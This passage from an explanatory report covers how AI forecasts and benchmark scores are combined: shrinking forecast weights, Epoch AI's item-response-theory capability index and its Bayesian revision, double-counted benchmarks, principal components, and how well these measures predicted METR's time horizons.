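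These methods protect against one person's mistake, such as a typing error or a misread question, but not against an error that most of the group shares. If four of the five forecasters extended the same faulty trend line and the fifth had better information, the median would discard the most useful forecast.

Another option is to estimate weights and then shrink them, or move them partway towards equality. In the original example, the inverse-variance weights are 0.8 and 0.2, and moving them halfway gives 0.65 and 0.35. A related method makes each weight inversely proportional to the mean squared error raised to some power k. Setting k = 0 gives equal weights, k = 1 gives 0.8 and 0.2, and k = 0.5 gives 0.67 and 0.33. The forecaster still has to choose how far to shrink, and the shorter the record, the closer she should stay to equal weights. Qian and colleagues instead treat the plain average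 as one more candidate forecast, so their method can fall back on it when it has the best record.

### Too few outcomes to weight AI forecasts

AI forecasters seldom have enough resolved forecasts to estimate weights. If three sources have each made one forecast a year for five years, estimating their weights would add 40% to the lowest achievable mean squared error, even in the favourable case that Elliott and Liao describe. With six sources, some set of weights would normally fit all five outcomes perfectly, even if none of them had any skill. Making one-year forecasts every quarter would give four times as many forecasts but less than four times as much information, because consecutive forecasts cover mostly the same period and tend to share the same surprises.

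When track records are short, Wang and colleagues recommend either a plain average or weights that ignore the correlations between errors, and mention trimmed and winsorized means as alternatives. Smith and Wallis also favour ignoring the correlations if a forecaster estimates weights at all. An AI forecaster could therefore start with equal weights and depart from them only for a large, well-documented difference in accuracy. She would still need to watch for redundant forecasts, since if nine of ten people extend the same trend line, a plain average gives that line 90% of the weight.

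Revisions to the outcomes are another problem. Epoch AI may rescale its index, so the figure a forecaster learns from may differ from the one used to settle the question. Kim and colleagues studied a similar problem with forecasts of electricity demand in seven European zones, where a provisional figure comes first and a final one months later. Their method improved forecasts of the final figures in all seven zones when it learned from final figures, but in only four when it learned from provisional ones.

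Weighting benchmarks is even harder. A full set of weights for the 59 benchmarks in Epoch AI's index would require 59 error variances and 1,711 covariances. Few models have scores on all 59, and even a complete set of scores wouldn't be enough, because nobody can calculate the errors without knowing the models' true capability.

Giving more weight to benchmarks that agree with the others can favor the worse ones, because benchmarks may agree by sharing an error. Suppose an analyst has the office-work measure from the earlier example and three of the exam-style benchmarks with the large shared error (variances of 4 for capability, 5 for the shared error and 1 for noise). The exams agree better with one another than with the office measure, so she might drop the office measure. Averaging the three exams gives an error variance of 5.3, compared with 3.1 for a plain average of all four measures.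 The best weights give 84% to the office measure and reduce the error variance to 0.84, but to justify them she would need evidence beyond the scores that the exams share an error.

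## How are many benchmark scores turned into one number?

Before weighting AI benchmarks, an analyst has to put their scores on a common scale. Suppose model A scores 95% on an easy benchmark and 70% on a moderate one, while model B scores 80% on the moderate one and 10% on a very hard one. A's average is 82.5% and B's is 45%, even though B did better on the only benchmark both models took.

Comparing models only on the benchmarks they share would avoid this, but most pairs of models share few. Ho and colleagues collected 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, which is 19% of the 6,802 scores in a complete table. Percentages also mean different things on different tests. Random guessing earns 25% on a four-option exam and nothing on a test with open answers, and gaining ten points can require a large improvement on one benchmark and a small one on another. Ho and colleagues therefore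 estimate the difficulty of each benchmark and the capability of each model together.

### A curve for each benchmark

Their method adapts item response theory, which examiners use to compare students who sat different exams. It predicts each score from three numbers:

score = σ(α(C − D))

C is the model's capability and D is the benchmark's difficulty, both on the same scale. The slope α describes how quickly scores on that benchmark rise with capability. The logistic curve, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), turns any number into a score between 0 and 1. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The curve flattens near 100% far above that level and near 0% far below it.

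The slope depends on how varied the tasks are. If all the tasks in a benchmark are about equally hard, models go from failing most of them to solving most of them over a short range of capability, so the curve is steep. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, with ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles. Both have a difficulty of 145.4 on the scale of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), but their slopes are 0.08 and 0.21:

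| Capability (ECI) | Expected score on WeirdML | Expected score on ARC-AGI |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 39% | 25% |
| 145 | 49% | 48% |
| 150 | 59% | 72% |

Raising a model's score from 20% to 80% takes about 35 ECI points on WeirdML and 13 on ARC-AGI, so ARC-AGI better separates models whose ability is close to its difficulty, while WeirdML is informative over a wider range of ability.

The exact shape of the curve seems to matter little. Ho and colleagues also tried a straight line cut off at 0% and 100%, and it fitted about as well. With either shape, the typical gap between predicted and actual scores was about ten percentage points.

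### Two benchmarks that disagree

Suppose a model scores 60% on WeirdML and 40% on ARC-AGI. Solving the formula for capability gives:

C = D + ln[score/(1 − score)] / α

The WeirdML score implies a capability of 145.4 + 0.405/0.08 ≈ 150.5, and the ARC-AGI score implies 145.4 − 0.405/0.21 ≈ 143.5. No single capability fits both scores, so least squares picks the one that minimises the sum of the squared residuals, where a residual is the actual score minus the predicted one. That capability is 144.4. There, the curves predict 48% on WeirdML and 45% on ARC-AGI, so the model scored 12 points above the first prediction and 5 points below the second.

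The estimate is much closer to 143.5 than to 150.5 because ARC-AGI has the steeper curve. Near the middle of each curve, one ECI point changes the expected score by about 5 percentage points on ARC-AGI and by 2 on WeirdML. If bad luck lowers a model's score by 5 percentage points, the implied capability therefore falls by 1 point on ARC-AGI but by 2.5 on WeirdML. Least squares gives the two implied capabilities weights of roughly 87% and 13%, which are the inverse-variance weights when the scores' errors are equally large and uncorrelated.

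### Fitting all the models and benchmarks together

The example took the difficulties and slopes as known, but the analyst has to estimate them from the same table of scores. If the models that score 80% on one benchmark score only 20% on another, the second must be harder. Models tested on both old and new benchmarks link the two, so the analyst can compare models that were never given the same test. Ho and colleagues kept only models with at least four scores to ensure enough links.

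The fit starts with every capability and difficulty at 0 and every slope at 1. A computer then adjusts them all to minimise the squared residuals plus a penalty on the squares of the parameters (L² regularisation). Without the penalty, a model that scored 0% on everything would have no finite best estimate of its capability, because a lower value would always fit slightly better. The calculation usually takes a few seconds.

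The scores alone can't determine the zero or the unit of the scale. Adding 10 to every capability and difficulty leaves each C − D unchanged. Doubling every slope while halving every capability and difficulty also leaves the predictions unchanged. Ho and colleagues therefore set the difficulty of one benchmark, a set of language puzzles called WinoGrande, to 0 and its slope to 1. That leaves 253 numbers to estimate from 1,324 scores.

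On this scale, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 1.81 and GPT-5 2.65. The last two score 130 and 150 on the ECI, so one unit on the original scale is about 24 ECI points, and GPT-4 would score about 125. A table Epoch AI published in September 2026, based on newer data, gives GPT-4 a score of 126.2, with an interval from 120.8 to 130.1.

Difficulty estimates are less reliable for the newest and hardest benchmarks. When nearly every model scores close to 0%, the scores show that a benchmark is hard but not how hard. Ho and colleagues think their method probably overestimates the difficulty of such benchmarks.

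### How the published index works now

Epoch AI has since replaced least squares with a Bayesian model, which gives a range of plausible values for each capability, difficulty and slope. An AI model's published ECI is the average of the plausible values for its capability, with a 90% interval. Barry (2026) writes in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* that the change gives the index better-justified uncertainty estimates and allows direct comparisons between models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 have no interval because they define the scale. Every other model's interval describes its position relative to them.

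The new version also estimates how noisy each benchmark is, while the original method assumes they are all equally noisy. Suppose ARC-AGI scores are typically 15 percentage points off the curve and WeirdML scores only 5. In the example above, WeirdML would then be slightly more informative than ARC-AGI despite its flatter curve, and the estimated capability would rise from 144.4 to about 147.

But the analyst can only estimate a benchmark's noise by checking how closely its scores follow a capability scale that she derived mostly from other benchmarks. If most of the benchmarks share an error, a benchmark without that error may look noisy and receive less weight. This could happen to the office-work measure in the earlier example with three exam-style tests.

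Epoch AI models benchmark scores with a beta distribution, which doesn't allow scores of exactly 0% or 100%, so Epoch AI changes these to 0.1% and 99.9%. Tim H (2026), in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*, objects that the results depend on this choice. They could, because the distribution's formula uses the logarithm of the odds, ln[score/(1 − score)], which is 6.9 for a score of 99.9% and 9.2 for 99.99%. Raising the upper cut-off by less than a tenth of a percentage point therefore makes a perfect score look considerably more impressive.

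Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* lists 13 benchmarks that Epoch AI runs itself, 32 with scores from outside leaderboards and 14 with scores that developers report. Before fitting, Epoch AI rescales multiple-choice results so that random guessing counts as 0%. A score of 55% on a four-option test becomes 40%, because it is 30 points above the guessing level out of a possible 75. At this stage, Epoch AI also corrects for faulty questions, as described earlier.

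If a model has several scores on one benchmark, for example from different amounts of thinking time, Epoch AI uses the highest. This suits an index of what a model can do at its best, but it also favors lucky scores. If five settings are equally good and each score has independent noise with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points, the highest score will be about 3.5 points too high on average. A model tested in many settings therefore has an advantage over one tested only once.

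To qualify, a model used to need any four scores, but now at least four must lie between 10% and 90% after rescaling, where the curves are steep enough for scores to be informative about capability. Once a model qualifies, its scores outside that range are used too. Even so, the intervals are wide compared with the gaps between leading models. In the September table, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scores 162.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro scores 161.7, each with an interval about 6 points wide. Epoch AI also refits all the data whenever new results arrive, so a model's value can shift slightly even if nobody has retested it.

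### When one benchmark counts twice

Both versions treat each score as separate evidence about a model. This is correct only if the residuals are independent, meaning that a model that scores higher than its capability predicts on one benchmark is no more likely to do so on another.

Ho and colleagues point out that splitting a benchmark into two of similar difficulty would effectively double its weight, even though the underlying answers would be the same. In the example, splitting WeirdML into two halves with scores of 60% each would raise the estimated capability from 144.4 to 145.0.

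The estimate would also look more precise than it is. Suppose the residuals on the two halves have a correlation of 0.8, perhaps because the model is unusually good at that style of task. By the formula for the effective number of estimates, the halves are worth 2/1.8 ≈ 1.1 independent benchmarks, but the method counts them as two. The true standard error of their average is about a third larger than the calculated one. Estimating each benchmark's noise separately doesn't solve this, because the error the halves share would still count twice.

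Double counting can happen even if nobody deliberately splits a benchmark. Epoch AI's list includes ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, OSWorld and OSWorld 2.0, and two difficulty levels of FrontierMath. Later versions usually contain new or harder tasks, so they add information, but probably less than an unrelated benchmark would. If a model has scores on both the first and second versions of FrontierMath, Epoch AI ignores the first score, which removes one source of double counting.

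Ho and colleagues suggest using the results on individual questions, as item response theory normally does. Splitting a benchmark would then make no difference, since the same questions would enter the calculation either way. They used overall scores because many benchmarks don't publish anything more detailed. But the knowledge test MMLU has about 16,000 questions, and if each counted as independent evidence, it would have hundreds of times as much influence as a benchmark with 50, so an analyst would still need to allow for errors that questions from the same benchmark share.

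### What a single number leaves out

Some residuals come from real differences in what models are good at. On SWE-bench Verified, which tests programming, Ho and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than its overall capability predicted and Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which tests models on images, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse. They call this weak evidence that Anthropic optimises its models more for code and Google DeepMind more for tasks involving images.

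This makes a model's index depend on which tests people run on it. Suppose a model performs like a typical model with an index of 155 on programming benchmarks and like one with an index of 145 on image benchmarks. If all the benchmarks are equally informative, three programming scores and one image score give it an index of 152.5, while one programming score and three image scores give it 147.5. That 5-point difference is about as large as the gain that once corresponded to a doubling of METR's time horizon. Adding more programming tests would make the first figure more stable but would not bring it closer to 150, the midpoint of the model's two levels.

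Epoch AI acknowledges that a highly specialised model can have a low ECI despite being very capable in its own field. It also publishes separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity, on the same scale as the general one. A model with a general ECI of 155 and a mathematics ECI of 160 does as well on mathematics benchmarks as expected of a model with a general ECI of 160. These indices are likely to be noisier because each needs only two benchmarks in its field. For forecasting programming ability, though, the extra noise may be a smaller problem than the many irrelevant skills included in a general index.

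### Principal components and model size

Principal component analysis can summarise the same scores with more than one number. It finds the weighted sum of benchmark scores that varies most across models, then the weighted sum that varies most among those uncorrelated with the first, and so on. Its standard form needs a score for every model on every benchmark.

*Observational Scaling Laws* (Yangjun Ruan, Chris Maddison and Tatsunori Hashimoto, 2024) used this method. According to Ho and colleagues, a few components explained much of the variation in benchmark scores, and within some model families these components rose steadily with the logarithm of training compute (the amount of calculation used to train a model). The paper then used the components, instead of model size, to predict how well models would do on other tasks.

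Greg Burnham ran a principal component analysis on nearly the same data as Ho and colleagues in 2025. Two components explained most of the variation. The first roughly matched Ho and colleagues' capability scale. Burnham named the second "Claudiness", because models that score high on it are good at programming but poor at vision and mathematics, as Claude models often are. A second number could therefore capture much of what a single index treats as unexplained error in each score.

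However, the first component can explain most of the variation without measuring capability. In the earlier example of two sets of ten benchmarks, every pair of scores had a correlation of 0.9. The first component explains 91% of the variation in both sets, even though one set has a large shared error and the other has none.

Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, argues that the dominant component mostly tracks a model's size. Larger models tend to do better on almost everything, so size is the strongest pattern in the scores. Kearns finds the same problem with factor models, which psychologists use to explain test results by a few hidden abilities plus measurement error. Factor models suit human test results because no scaling law links human abilities to a known design parameter. Principal components also ignore measurement error, so they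 fit the benchmarks at hand too closely.

Kearns's alternative has two stages. A model's size helps predict its capabilities, and those capabilities then predict its scores, with some measurement error. Kearns tested this on results from the OpenLLM Leaderboard. The method removed the dominant factor that seemed to represent size, and its capability estimates predicted scores on other benchmarks better than Ruan and colleagues' approach did.

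If larger models are more capable, an accurate capability scale will be correlated with model size. The correlation becomes a problem when the scale underrates small models that are unusually good or overrates large ones that are unusually poor. Kearns's method is also hard to apply to the models that matter most to forecasters, because their developers seldom publish the sizes. Ho and colleagues leave size, training compute and release dates out of their calculation, so they can later study how capability relates to each.

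### Pulling uncertain estimates towards the average

A model with only a few scores can get an extreme estimate by luck. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) deals with this by moving imprecise estimates towards the average of comparable models. Zhu fitted a capability scale to 4,605 scores for 782 models to measure how fast the price of AI falls when quality is held constant. This scale also has the double-counting problem, because when a model has several published scores on the same benchmark, each counts as a separate observation.

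The adjustment depends on how precise the estimate is:

adjusted capability = group average + λ × (estimate − group average)

λ = τ² / (τ² + s²)

Here, s is the standard error of the model's estimate, and τ² is the variance of true capability within groups. In Zhu's main version, each group contains the models whose prices first appear in his data in the same month, and τ² is 0.275. A model with the median standard error, 0.135, keeps 94% of its distance from the group average, while one with the largest, 3.337, keeps 2%.

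Zhu compares this adjustment with two alternatives and doesn't claim that it is the right one. The first alternative uses the unadjusted estimates. The second, which he had committed to in advance, repeats the analysis with capabilities drawn at random from their plausible ranges. Prices fell by an estimated 53% a year with the adjustment, 59% with the unadjusted estimates and 40% with the random draws.

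The highest of many noisy estimates is usually too high, so moving it towards the average makes a forecast of the best AI model more accurate in most cases. But the adjustment can make forecasters underestimate a truly exceptional new model, which often has few scores at first. If its estimate is 1 unit above its group's average, with a standard error of 0.5, the adjustment cuts its lead to 0.52 until testers have run more benchmarks.

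## Does a combined measure predict better than a single benchmark?

Researchers can't observe a model's true capability directly, so they test a capability index by checking whether it predicts other results. One test is to estimate an existing model's score on a benchmark that nobody has run on it. A harder test is to forecast the scores of models that don't exist yet, which also requires guessing how fast AI will improve. An index can pass either test without measuring capability well, because an error that raises both the index and the result it predicts makes the prediction look more accurate.

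### From an index to a time horizon

Ho and colleagues used their capability scale to predict METR's time horizons. They chose about 60% of the models in METR's data at random, fitted a straight line relating capability to the logarithm of the horizon, and used the line to predict the horizons of the other 40%. They measured success with R²:

R² = 1 − (sum of squared errors) / (sum of squared distances from the average)

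R² is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for guessing the average for every model, and negative for anything worse. The capability scale's predictions had an R² of 0.85.

They then tried each benchmark by itself. Twenty of the 38 had scores for fewer than five of METR's models, too few for a test. The median R² of the other 18 was 0.62. GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, reached 0.75, and FrontierMath reached 0.97, though with only about ten models. Six benchmarks did better than the combined scale, but none had more than 13 models, about half as many as the combined scale. SWE-bench Verified had a negative R², even though it tests programming and METR's tasks are mostly software work.

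These samples are tiny. The combined scale had about 26 models, leaving about ten for the test. If we treat R² as a squared correlation, a result of 0.85 on ten models has a 95% interval from roughly 0.5 to 0.96. The benchmarks were also tested on different sets of models, so prediction was easier for some than for others. The results favour the combined scale over a typical benchmark, but they don't establish whether the best single benchmark would do as well. A forecaster wouldn't know in advance which benchmark would be best, though, so the median benchmark is probably the fairer comparison.

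The line Ho and colleagues fitted is:

time horizon in minutes = exp(3.69C − 4.58)

For GPT-5, which has a capability of C = 2.65, the line predicts a time horizon of 181 minutes, compared with the 137 minutes METR had measured. The predicted horizon doubles with every 0.19 units of capability, or about 4.5 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), so one ECI point changes the prediction by about 17%. Epoch AI's interval for Gemini 3 Pro is almost 7 points wide. Even if the line is exactly right, the highest predicted horizon in that interval is nearly three times the lowest.

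Anyone repeating this test with the current ECI should first remove METR's horizons from the index, which would otherwise be used to predict one of its own inputs.

A high R² is also easier to get when the models span several years. Epoch AI's *Benchmark scores are well correlated* points out that models released years apart differ on almost any task, which helps explain the high correlations for METR's horizons and FrontierMath. Suppose the predictions are typically wrong by a factor of two, which is 0.69 in natural logarithms. If the logarithms of the horizons have a standard deviation of 1.8, as they might over several years, R² is 1 − 0.69²/1.8² = 0.85. Among models released within a few months of each other, the standard deviation might be only 0.5. The same errors would give an R² of −0.92, meaning the predictions would be worse than guessing that all the models had the same horizon.

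### Predicting one benchmark from the others

*One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) reports a larger test using data from Artificial Analysis, which evaluates every model in the same way. The test covered the 96 configurations (each a model at one setting, such as a particular level of reasoning effort) that had scores on all 12 benchmarks in July 2026. Four of the benchmarks imitate paid professional work or tasks that require several steps with software tools. Zhu hid each of these four in turn and predicted it from the other 11, fitting a formula to four of five groups of configurations and using it to predict the scores in the fifth.

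The table gives the best result for each kind of information, averaged over the four hidden benchmarks. The typical error is in standard deviations of the hidden benchmark's scores:

| Information used | R² | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Release date and model scale | 0.46 | 0.74 |
| Average of the 11 benchmarks | 0.77 | 0.47 |
| First of three factors | 0.11 | 0.95 |
| All three factors | 0.81 | 0.43 |

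The three factors estimate separate abilities behind the scores. Using all three instead of the plain average reduced the typical error by about 9%. The 95% interval for the improvement in mean squared error excluded zero, and the result was nearly the same when Zhu kept only one configuration of each of 89 models.

How much the three factors improve prediction depends on the baseline. They explain 81% of the variance, compared with 77% for the plain average and 11% for the first factor alone. The plain average is the better stand-in for a general index, because the first factor is only one of three correlated factors that divide up the differences between models.

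Even the small advantage over the plain average depends on the prediction method. It appeared with two forms of linear regression and reversed with two methods based on decision trees, although those were less accurate overall. One of the four benchmarks, τ²-Bench, showed no clear improvement when Zhu tested it separately. The 11 predictors included the other three work-related benchmarks, and Zhu didn't run the harder test of hiding all four at once.

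Zhu compared different ways of combining benchmarks, but the correlations between the scores also allow an estimate of how well a single benchmark would do. Put every benchmark on a scale with a variance of 1 and suppose that every pair of scores has the same correlation, r. The average of k benchmarks has a variance of [1 + (k − 1)r]/k and a covariance of r with the hidden one. It therefore explains this share of the hidden benchmark's variance:

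share explained = kr² / [1 + (k − 1)r]

The average correlation between Zhu's benchmarks was 0.79. Epoch AI found a median of 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories, such as mathematics and programming. Both are correlations between ranks, so the results are approximate:

| Benchmarks averaged | r = 0.79 | r = 0.68 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62% | 46% |
| 3 | 73% | 59% |
| 11 | 77% | 65% |
| No limit | 79% | 68% |

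For 11 benchmarks, the formula gives the same 77% that Zhu found, though such a close match is partly luck. A typical single benchmark would explain about 62%. Most of the gain from combining benchmarks comes from the first few, as it does with forecasts. The formula uses only the correlation between scores, so the gain would be the same whether the benchmarks shared a capability or an error.

Release date and scale alone explain 46% of the variance in Zhu's test, so one benchmark predicts another in large part because both track how new and large a model is. Zhu reports that Kearns found something similar on an older leaderboard, where removing the effect of model size lowered the average correlation between tasks from 0.64 to 0.48. Squaring the correlation gives the share of one task's variance that another explains, which would fall from 41% to 23%.

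Kearns's method predicted held-out tasks better than principal components did, but all the tasks came from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning problems. The held-out tasks were therefore probably more similar to the others than a new benchmark would be. The result is a reason to prefer Kearns's method to principal components for combining scores, but it doesn't show how much either improves on a single benchmark.

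### Predictions published before METR's results

In tests on old data, researchers can try several methods and report the one that works. They can't do that when they publish a prediction first. In December 2025, Epoch AI used the ECI to predict METR's horizons for three recent models. Mordi reported the predictions, along with an R² of 0.92 for the relationship between the ECI and METR's earlier results. METR's current estimates are quite different:

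| Model | Predicted from the ECI | METR's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 4.9 hours | 3.7 hours |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.5 hours | 5.9 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.6 hours | 4.9 hours |

The model predicted to have the longest horizon actually had the shortest. The predictions were typically off by a factor of about 1.65, while the horizons differed by a factor of only 1.6. The R² of 0.92 across several years of models therefore did not show how well the ECI could rank three models released within weeks of each other.

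METR's later change to its task suite doesn't explain the miss for Claude Opus 4.5, which had a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes on the old suite. Noise in METR's own measurements may explain some of it, since even a perfect index would miss a target this uncertain. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists 95% intervals of 2.7 to 10.4 hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and 3.3 to 13.6 hours for GPT-5.2. The prediction for GPT-5.2 is just inside its interval, and the one for Claude Opus 4.5 is just outside. METR (2026) had measured how long people take on only 5 of the 31 longest tasks in its new suite, and estimated the rest.

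Another attempt, in February 2026, shows how an estimate can depend on which scores developers choose to publish. To estimate the horizons of Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex before METR measured them, an independent analyst added four newer benchmarks to the ECI's data and refitted the scale using ten difficult benchmarks. The analyst then related the new scale to METR's horizons for eight models from 2025, giving more weight to the stronger models.

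Anthropic and OpenAI had each published only a few scores, and Terminal-Bench 2.0 was the only benchmark they had in common. GPT-5.3-Codex scored 65% on it and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 63%. But Claude Opus 4.6 also had an extremely high score on ARC-AGI-2, the hardest benchmark in the set. This raised its predicted horizon far above the 7.9 hours that the analyst's Twitter followers expected on average.

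The analyst thought both predictions were too high and lowered them to about 8.7 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 and 8.25 hours for GPT-5.3-Codex. Anthropic had published the ARC-AGI-2 score but none for SWE-Bench Pro, a programming benchmark, and may have picked the results that looked best. OpenAI might have done the same.

Averaging the published scores doesn't remove the error caused by selective reporting, because the scores share that error. Suppose a developer runs ten equally informative benchmarks, and the capability implied by each score varies around the true value with a standard deviation of 5 ECI points. The average of all ten would be close to the true value. If the developer publishes only the best four, their average will be about 4.5 points too high, enough to double the horizon predicted by Ho and colleagues' line.

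Soon afterwards, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with scores on many benchmarks. Few other models had results on the newer benchmarks, so its scores lowered the estimated difficulty of ARC-AGI-2 and raised that of SWE-Bench Pro. Claude Opus 4.6 had gained from its ARC-AGI-2 score and GPT-5.3-Codex had a SWE-Bench Pro score, so the refitted scale put GPT-5.3-Codex slightly ahead, although neither model had been changed or retested.

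METR's estimates are now 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 and 5.8 hours for GPT-5.3-Codex. The analyst's adjusted predictions were too low for Claude Opus 4.6 and too high for GPT-5.3-Codex, each by a factor of about 1.4. The correction for selective reporting was therefore too large for Anthropic's model and too small for OpenAI's. The analyst had also noticed that Anthropic's earlier models tended to do slightly worse on METR's tasks than the scale predicted, and that several of OpenAI's did better, but these two models showed the opposite pattern. METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 to 60.6 hours, so the true error in that prediction could be much smaller or larger.

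The refitted scale predicted a time horizon of 11 hours for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The analyst trusted this prediction more because Google had included at least one relatively weak score, but Metavert puts METR's estimate between 6 and 7 hours. Epoch AI's prediction for Gemini 3 Pro had also been too high. Google's models may be better at other things than at METR's software tasks, but two models aren't enough to justify a correction for Google, especially when the pattern for Anthropic and OpenAI had just failed to hold.

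Anthropic publishes its own version of the ECI, which adds results from its internal tests, but this hasn't settled the question either. In *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI*, a statistical consultant read the values off Anthropic's chart and found that they correlated with the logarithm of past 50% time horizons, with an R² above 0.99. The resulting prediction for Claude Mythos Preview was a time horizon of 40.3 hours at a 50% success rate and 5.5 hours at 80%.

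METR couldn't check the first figure, because it was far above the 16-hour limit of a suite that METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) had already described as nearly saturated. The 80% horizon was easier to measure and came to 3 hours 6 minutes, little more than half of the prediction. But the comparison isn't a fair test of the index, because METR had tested an early version of the model, while Anthropic's index value was for the version it launched in April. *Predicting Opus 4.8's Time Horizon from its AECI* cites an analysis by the UK's AI Security Institute that found a substantial gap between the two versions on some cybersecurity tests.

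The prediction also changed without any new result from METR. Anthropic calculated the index from 11 evaluations instead of 25 when it released Claude Opus 4.8. The consultant refitted the line, and the 50% prediction for Mythos Preview fell from 40.3 hours to 33.8. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* got a much higher 87 hours by converting Mythos Preview's lead over Claude Opus 4.6 into 2.86 doublings and starting from Opus 4.6's 12 hours. This method carries over all the uncertainty in the starting point. With METR's interval of 5.3 to 60.6 hours for Opus 4.6, the method gives anywhere from 38 to 440 hours.

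### Forecasting models that do not exist yet

A forecaster has no scores for a future model. She can extend the trend on the benchmark she cares about, or forecast a combined measure and convert the result into a benchmark score. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) compared these approaches on 38 models and six benchmarks.

The forecasting approaches started from either a model's release date or its training compute. One approach fitted an S-shaped curve to predict the benchmark score directly from this input. The others fitted a straight line to predict an intermediate measure of general ability, then a curve to predict the score from that measure. The intermediate measure was either the first principal component of the benchmark scores or the model's rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers and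 choose the better one.

To backtest the methods, the researchers sorted the models by release date into four groups of nine or ten. They fitted each method to the first group and predicted the second, then fitted it to the first two and predicted the third, and finally used three groups to predict the fourth. They counted only the errors for models at the frontier, meaning those that no earlier model (or, for compute, no smaller one) had beaten. The table gives the root mean squared error in percentage points:

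| Intermediate measure | Starting from compute | Starting from release date |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| Chatbot Arena rating | 19.7 | 9.5 |
| First principal component | 10.5 | 8.2 |

In forecasts based on release dates, predicting the principal component first reduced the error by about a third compared with extending the benchmark's own trend. In forecasts based on compute, it reduced the error by only 12%, and predicting the Chatbot Arena rating first made the error much larger. An intermediate measure can therefore make a forecast worse if the forecaster predicts that measure badly.

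This backtest comes closest to answering the question directly for forecasters, but it is small. It has only three test periods, each with at most a few frontier models, and Pimpale and colleagues warn that the errors are likely to be noisy. The results on the six benchmarks are also not independent, because the same models appear in all of them. A model that was unexpectedly good probably beat the forecasts on several benchmarks at once.

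The researchers also tested the conversion by itself, using all the models and giving each method the true value of the measure. The principal component predicted a benchmark it didn't include with an error of 6.8 percentage points, compared with 8.0 for the Chatbot Arena rating, 10.2 for compute and 14.6 for release date. This supports the results from existing models, and it is a stricter test because the predicted models were always newer than the ones used to fit the curve.

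For their forecasts, Pimpale and colleagues used the Chatbot Arena rating, which came second in the backtest but was available for almost every leading model. They forecast that by January 2026 the best models would solve 54% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified with a simple set of tools, and 87% with the best publicly known setup. The gap between setups was already large when they wrote, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet solving about 33% using their simple tools and 62% using the best public setup.

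The two forecasts are 33 points apart, more than three times the method's typical error in the backtest. How developers set up a model could therefore matter more to its score than the choice of forecasting method. A score from early 2026 tests the forecast only if the setup matches. The researchers also warned that both figures might be too low, because their method ignored the gains from letting models reason for longer. (Ho and colleagues' scale slightly underestimated progress when they extended its trend from September 2024, probably for a similar reason.)

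In January 2026, one forecaster gave a median of 169 for the highest ECI score at the end of the year and a median of 24 hours for the longest time horizon METR would report. Epoch AI finds that the highest ECI score has risen steadily by 14 points a year since September 2024. Continuing at that rate from Gemini 3 Pro's 154 in November 2025 would bring it to about 170 by the end of 2026, very close to the forecast of 169. The horizon forecast is harder to score because METR's Time Horizon 1.1 suite can only measure horizons reliably up to 16 hours.

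If the longest horizon turned out to be 40 hours, it would be 0.74 doublings above 24, which Ho and colleagues' line converts to about 3.3 ECI points. That would be an ordinary miss on the ECI, smaller than the width of the interval around a typical leading model. The forecaster also put the chance of a horizon above roughly 40 hours at 20%, so this result would not be very surprising. The same error looks larger in hours than on an index, so forecasters should convert both measures to the same scale before deciding which was easier to predict.

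## How far do AI benchmarks share their errors?

Nobody has measured the error correlation ρ for AI benchmarks, because that would require knowing each model's true capability. Researchers have measured how closely benchmark scores agree, which limits how large ρ can be, and have documented several errors that can affect many benchmarks at once.

### How closely the scores agree

Epoch AI compared how 17 benchmarks rank models. The median rank correlation was 0.79 for pairs of benchmarks in the same subject area, such as mathematics or programming, and 0.68 for pairs in different areas. (One paragraph of the analysis swaps these figures, but its summary and Epoch AI's newsletter both give 0.79 for the same subject area.) Some pairs may have had as few as five models in common, and with five models, two unrelated benchmarks would reach a rank correlation of 0.7 or more about 12% of the time.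 The medians are therefore more reliable than the figure for any one pair.

Zhu's 12 benchmarks, which have no missing scores, also had an average correlation of 0.79. Every pair was positively correlated, and the four work-related benchmarks correlated with the academic ones almost as strongly as with each other. Outside this set, one exception is chess puzzles. Models' ability at these puzzles, which Zhu estimated from individual questions, had a rank correlation of only 0.098 with his general capability scale.

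Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and labelled each benchmark by what its creators meant it to measure. For capabilities such as reasoning and knowledge, benchmarks with the same label often agreed no better than benchmarks with different labels. Safety benchmarks with the same label often agreed only weakly. BBQ, for example, is meant to measure social bias, but its accuracy scores ranked models more like reasoning tests did than like other bias tests did. A forecaster who averages several "reasoning" benchmarks therefore can't assume that reasoning is what they have in common.

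### Agreement that comes from progress over time

Part of this agreement arises because newer models do better on almost every benchmark. In Zhu's data, the first of three factors accounted for 74.5% of the variation that the benchmarks shared, and release date accounted for about half of the variation in that factor (R² = 0.505). When Zhu removed the part of each score that release date could predict and repeated the analysis, the first factor's share fell to 59.6%.

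This drop of 14.9 percentage points is very uncertain. Its 95% interval runs from a fall of 32.7 points to a rise of 5.3, so the data are consistent with no drop. When Zhu kept only one configuration of each model, the drop was 24.1 points.

A simple formula shows how much date could matter. If every pair of benchmarks correlates at r, and release date explains a share d of the variance in each, the correlation that remains after removing date is:

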